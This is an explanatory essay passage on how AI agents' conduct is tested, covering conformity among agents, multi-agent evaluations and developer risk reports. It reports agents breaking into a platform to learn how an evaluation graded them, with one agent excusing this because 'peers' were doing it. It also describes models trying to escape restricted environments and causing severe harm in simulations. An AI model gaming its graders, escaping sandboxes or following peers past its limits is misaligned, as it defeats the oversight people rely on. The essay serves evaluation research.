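De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied how agents behave when they can see each other's opinions. A typical simulation used 50 copies of one model, each holding one of two opposing opinions. At each step, the researchers picked an agent at random, told it the opinions of all the others and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, and the instructions did not reward agreement. The researchers ran such simulations 25 times from each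 of seven starting points, ranging from a large majority for one opinion to a large majority for the other. In all, they tested nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, always moved towards the first opinion if they started evenly divided. If 70 per cent of the agents started with the second opinion, some groups moved to the first and others settled on the second. If 90 per cent started with the second, nearly all groups stayed there. De Marzo and colleagues call it collective misalignment when a group settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. It did not happen with every pair or model. Groups of Gemma always settled on renewable energy over fossil fuels, and for the gender pair, groups of Llama 3.1 8B always moved to self-identification.

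Two quantities explain most of these results. Let *m* be the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 when everyone holds the second opinion to +1 when everyone holds the first. The chance that an agent chooses the first opinion is then approximately:

*P*(*m*) = ½ (1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)])

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1, *β* measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* measures its own preference for the first opinion. A group can get stuck on the opinion its agents do not prefer if *β* is large enough and *h* is small enough. This was possible for more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, 60 per cent with Gemini and 30 per cent with ChatGPT.

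The formula also shows that two agents can look identical in one test and behave quite differently among other agents. When the other agents are evenly divided, *m* is zero and an agent's behaviour depends only on the product of *β* and *h*. The next table compares two invented agents for which that product is 0.2.

| | Strong conformist (*β* = 2, *h* = 0.1) | Weak conformist (*β* = 0.5, *h* = 0.4) |
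|---|---|---|
| Chooses the first opinion when the others are evenly divided | 60% | 60% |
| Chooses it when 90% of the others hold the second | 6% | 40% |
| Share holding it once a group that started 90% against has settled | about 3% | about 68% |

A tester who examined each agent only when the others were evenly divided would expect both to behave the same way. Conformity can also improve conduct. If the first opinion is the better one and 90 per cent of the others hold it, the strong conformist chooses it 97 per cent of the time. An agent tested alone can therefore look worse than it will be among well-behaved colleagues.

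These results are weaker evidence about conduct than about opinions. The agents only stated which side they supported, so the objection to questionnaires applies here too. The experimenters created the opposing majorities, and a group that started evenly divided did not develop one. In this study, "misaligned" means going against the group's own preference, which is not necessarily harmful.

An agent's susceptibility to a majority can also affect its decisions. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, found that two cases that a model judged almost identically on its own could lead to clearly different decisions when copies of it worked in a group.

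An incident in the summer of 2026 suggests that the presence of other agents affects an agent's conduct outside the laboratory as well. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Großmann quotes one agent that recognised this was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Anthropic learned from its own incidents that an agent's stated reason may not be what moved it, and this agent also mentioned that its task was impossible. In a simplified simulation where models could find notes left by other agents, Anthropic saw none of its released models behave in the same way. The notes alone evidently did not change those models' conduct, but reading notes is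 a much weaker influence than working alongside hundreds of active agents.

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that good conduct by individual agents does not guarantee good conduct by a group. Yet when they started groups with 95 per cent of agents on the side the agents did not prefer, their formula for how an individual agent responds predicted fairly accurately which groups would stay there. So a tester can learn a good deal about a group by examining one agent at a time, provided that the tests vary what the agent is told about the others.

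### What testers can do with a model but not with a person

Predicting conduct in use from tests is in some ways much safer for an AI agent than for a person. An employer can watch only a small part of a cashier's life, and the cashier will remember the trial week. A developer can copy an agent, test the copies in thousands of situations, and then deploy the same weights with no memory of the tests. One agent can take more tests in an hour than any child took for Hartshorne and May.

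A developer can also rerun an agent from an earlier point with one thing changed and see what difference it makes. Anthropic did this with the reminder of the task. Isen and Levin could not observe the same telephone caller both with and without a dime.

Replays can also distinguish disposition from luck. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model eventually realised that it had reached a real system and stopped. When the researchers replayed the incident, the model carried on in most of the replays, so stopping may have been luck, although an observer who saw a person stop would probably credit him with a conscience. One weakness of the replays is that they start partway through, and misconduct earlier in the record may encourage more of it.

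Once testers know which features matter, they can build them into an evaluation. In Anthropic's reconstruction, Claude Mythos 5 behaved much worse than the other seven models tested, which fits what happened on the real internet. This is encouraging, although the researchers designed the reconstruction after the incident. An evaluation that identified a badly behaved model before an incident would be a better demonstration.

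Testing many copies of an agent doesn't help if the evaluation has a flaw that affects every copy. For example, a simulated colleague's messages may sound like a language model because one wrote them, and an agent that notices this once will probably notice it in thousands of similar tests. More tests would then give a very precise estimate of how the agent behaves in simulations, which may differ from how it behaves in deployment. Copying also makes errors in evaluation more harmful. A dishonest cashier steals from one shop, but if an agent is disposed to misbehave in a certain situation, every copy that meets the situation is likely to misbehave in the same way.

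### Low risk because of limited ability

Companies that develop AI already use such evidence to judge how dangerous their models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive from context-dependent misalignment, which roughly corresponds to the difference between a global trait and a behavioural signature. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that its models had severe pervasive misalignment that it did not know about, partly because of its alignment tests. It was less able to rule out context-dependent misalignment, and argued instead that the expected harm from it was low. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic thought, and that some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

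Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed these claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

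The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

The reason for their verdict matters, because a conclusion that rests on what a model *cannot* do holds only while the model's abilities stay limited. Such a conclusion does not require any of the four assumptions about how the model is disposed to act. In the same way, someone who trusts a new clerk because he has no access to the company's account has not judged his honesty, and will need a different reason once he gets access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, also judged that the catastrophic risks it examined were low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning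 threshold for automating research and development. As models become more capable, developers will have to rely more on evidence about the models' dispositions.

### Choosing tests and reporting results

To improve that evidence, testers should first spend more effort on new situations and less on repeating old ones. Drawing situations from records of real use would help, because test writers can easily overlook the conditions that matter, as Anthropic did. Anthropic is now extending its evaluations to tasks that run for thousands of turns, tasks that are impossible as specified and settings with several agents. Testers also need to keep some situations out of training, so that a good score is not merely the result of practice.

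Evaluations should also include other agents whenever the deployed agent will meet them. An easy first step is to tell one agent that most of its colleagues favour a certain action, vary the size of the majority, and record how the agent's conduct changes. This gives a response curve like the one De Marzo and colleagues measured, but for actions instead of opinions. Testers can then check predictions based on the curve by running an actual group of agents.

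How closely the test group can resemble the real one depends on who controls the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, distinguish systems that one organisation runs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company that runs every agent can test the whole system. A company that releases an agent onto the open internet does not know which other agents it will meet, so it can only test the agent with a sample of likely ones and keep monitoring it after release.

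Finally, testers should report how an agent behaved in each kind of situation as well as its average. The next table does this for four of the eight models in Anthropic's simulations. The first column of figures shows how often each model did something severely harmful in a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution. The second shows how often it tried to escape a restricted environment during a coding task that it could not otherwise finish.

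| Model | Cybersecurity exercise | Coding task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 37% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 16.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 have nearly the same average but different profiles, much like Max and Nina at the summer camp. The two rates correlate at only about .22 across all eight models, and at −.26 without Claude Mythos 5. Eight models are far too few to establish either figure, and Anthropic warns that the order of the models depends on details of the automated tester. But averaging the two rates would clearly hide differences between models that a customer needs to know about.

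A customer can combine such a profile with an estimate of how often each situation will arise. If nine in ten of the difficult cases an agent meets are blocked coding tasks and the rest are like the cybersecurity exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 would misbehave in about 53 per cent of difficult cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in about 35 per cent. With the proportions reversed, the rates would be about 25 and 39 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 would be the better choice. The simulations were designed to provoke misconduct, so the rates in real use would probably be lower. Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in deployment, so a customer cannot calculate an overall failure rate even from an accurate profile.
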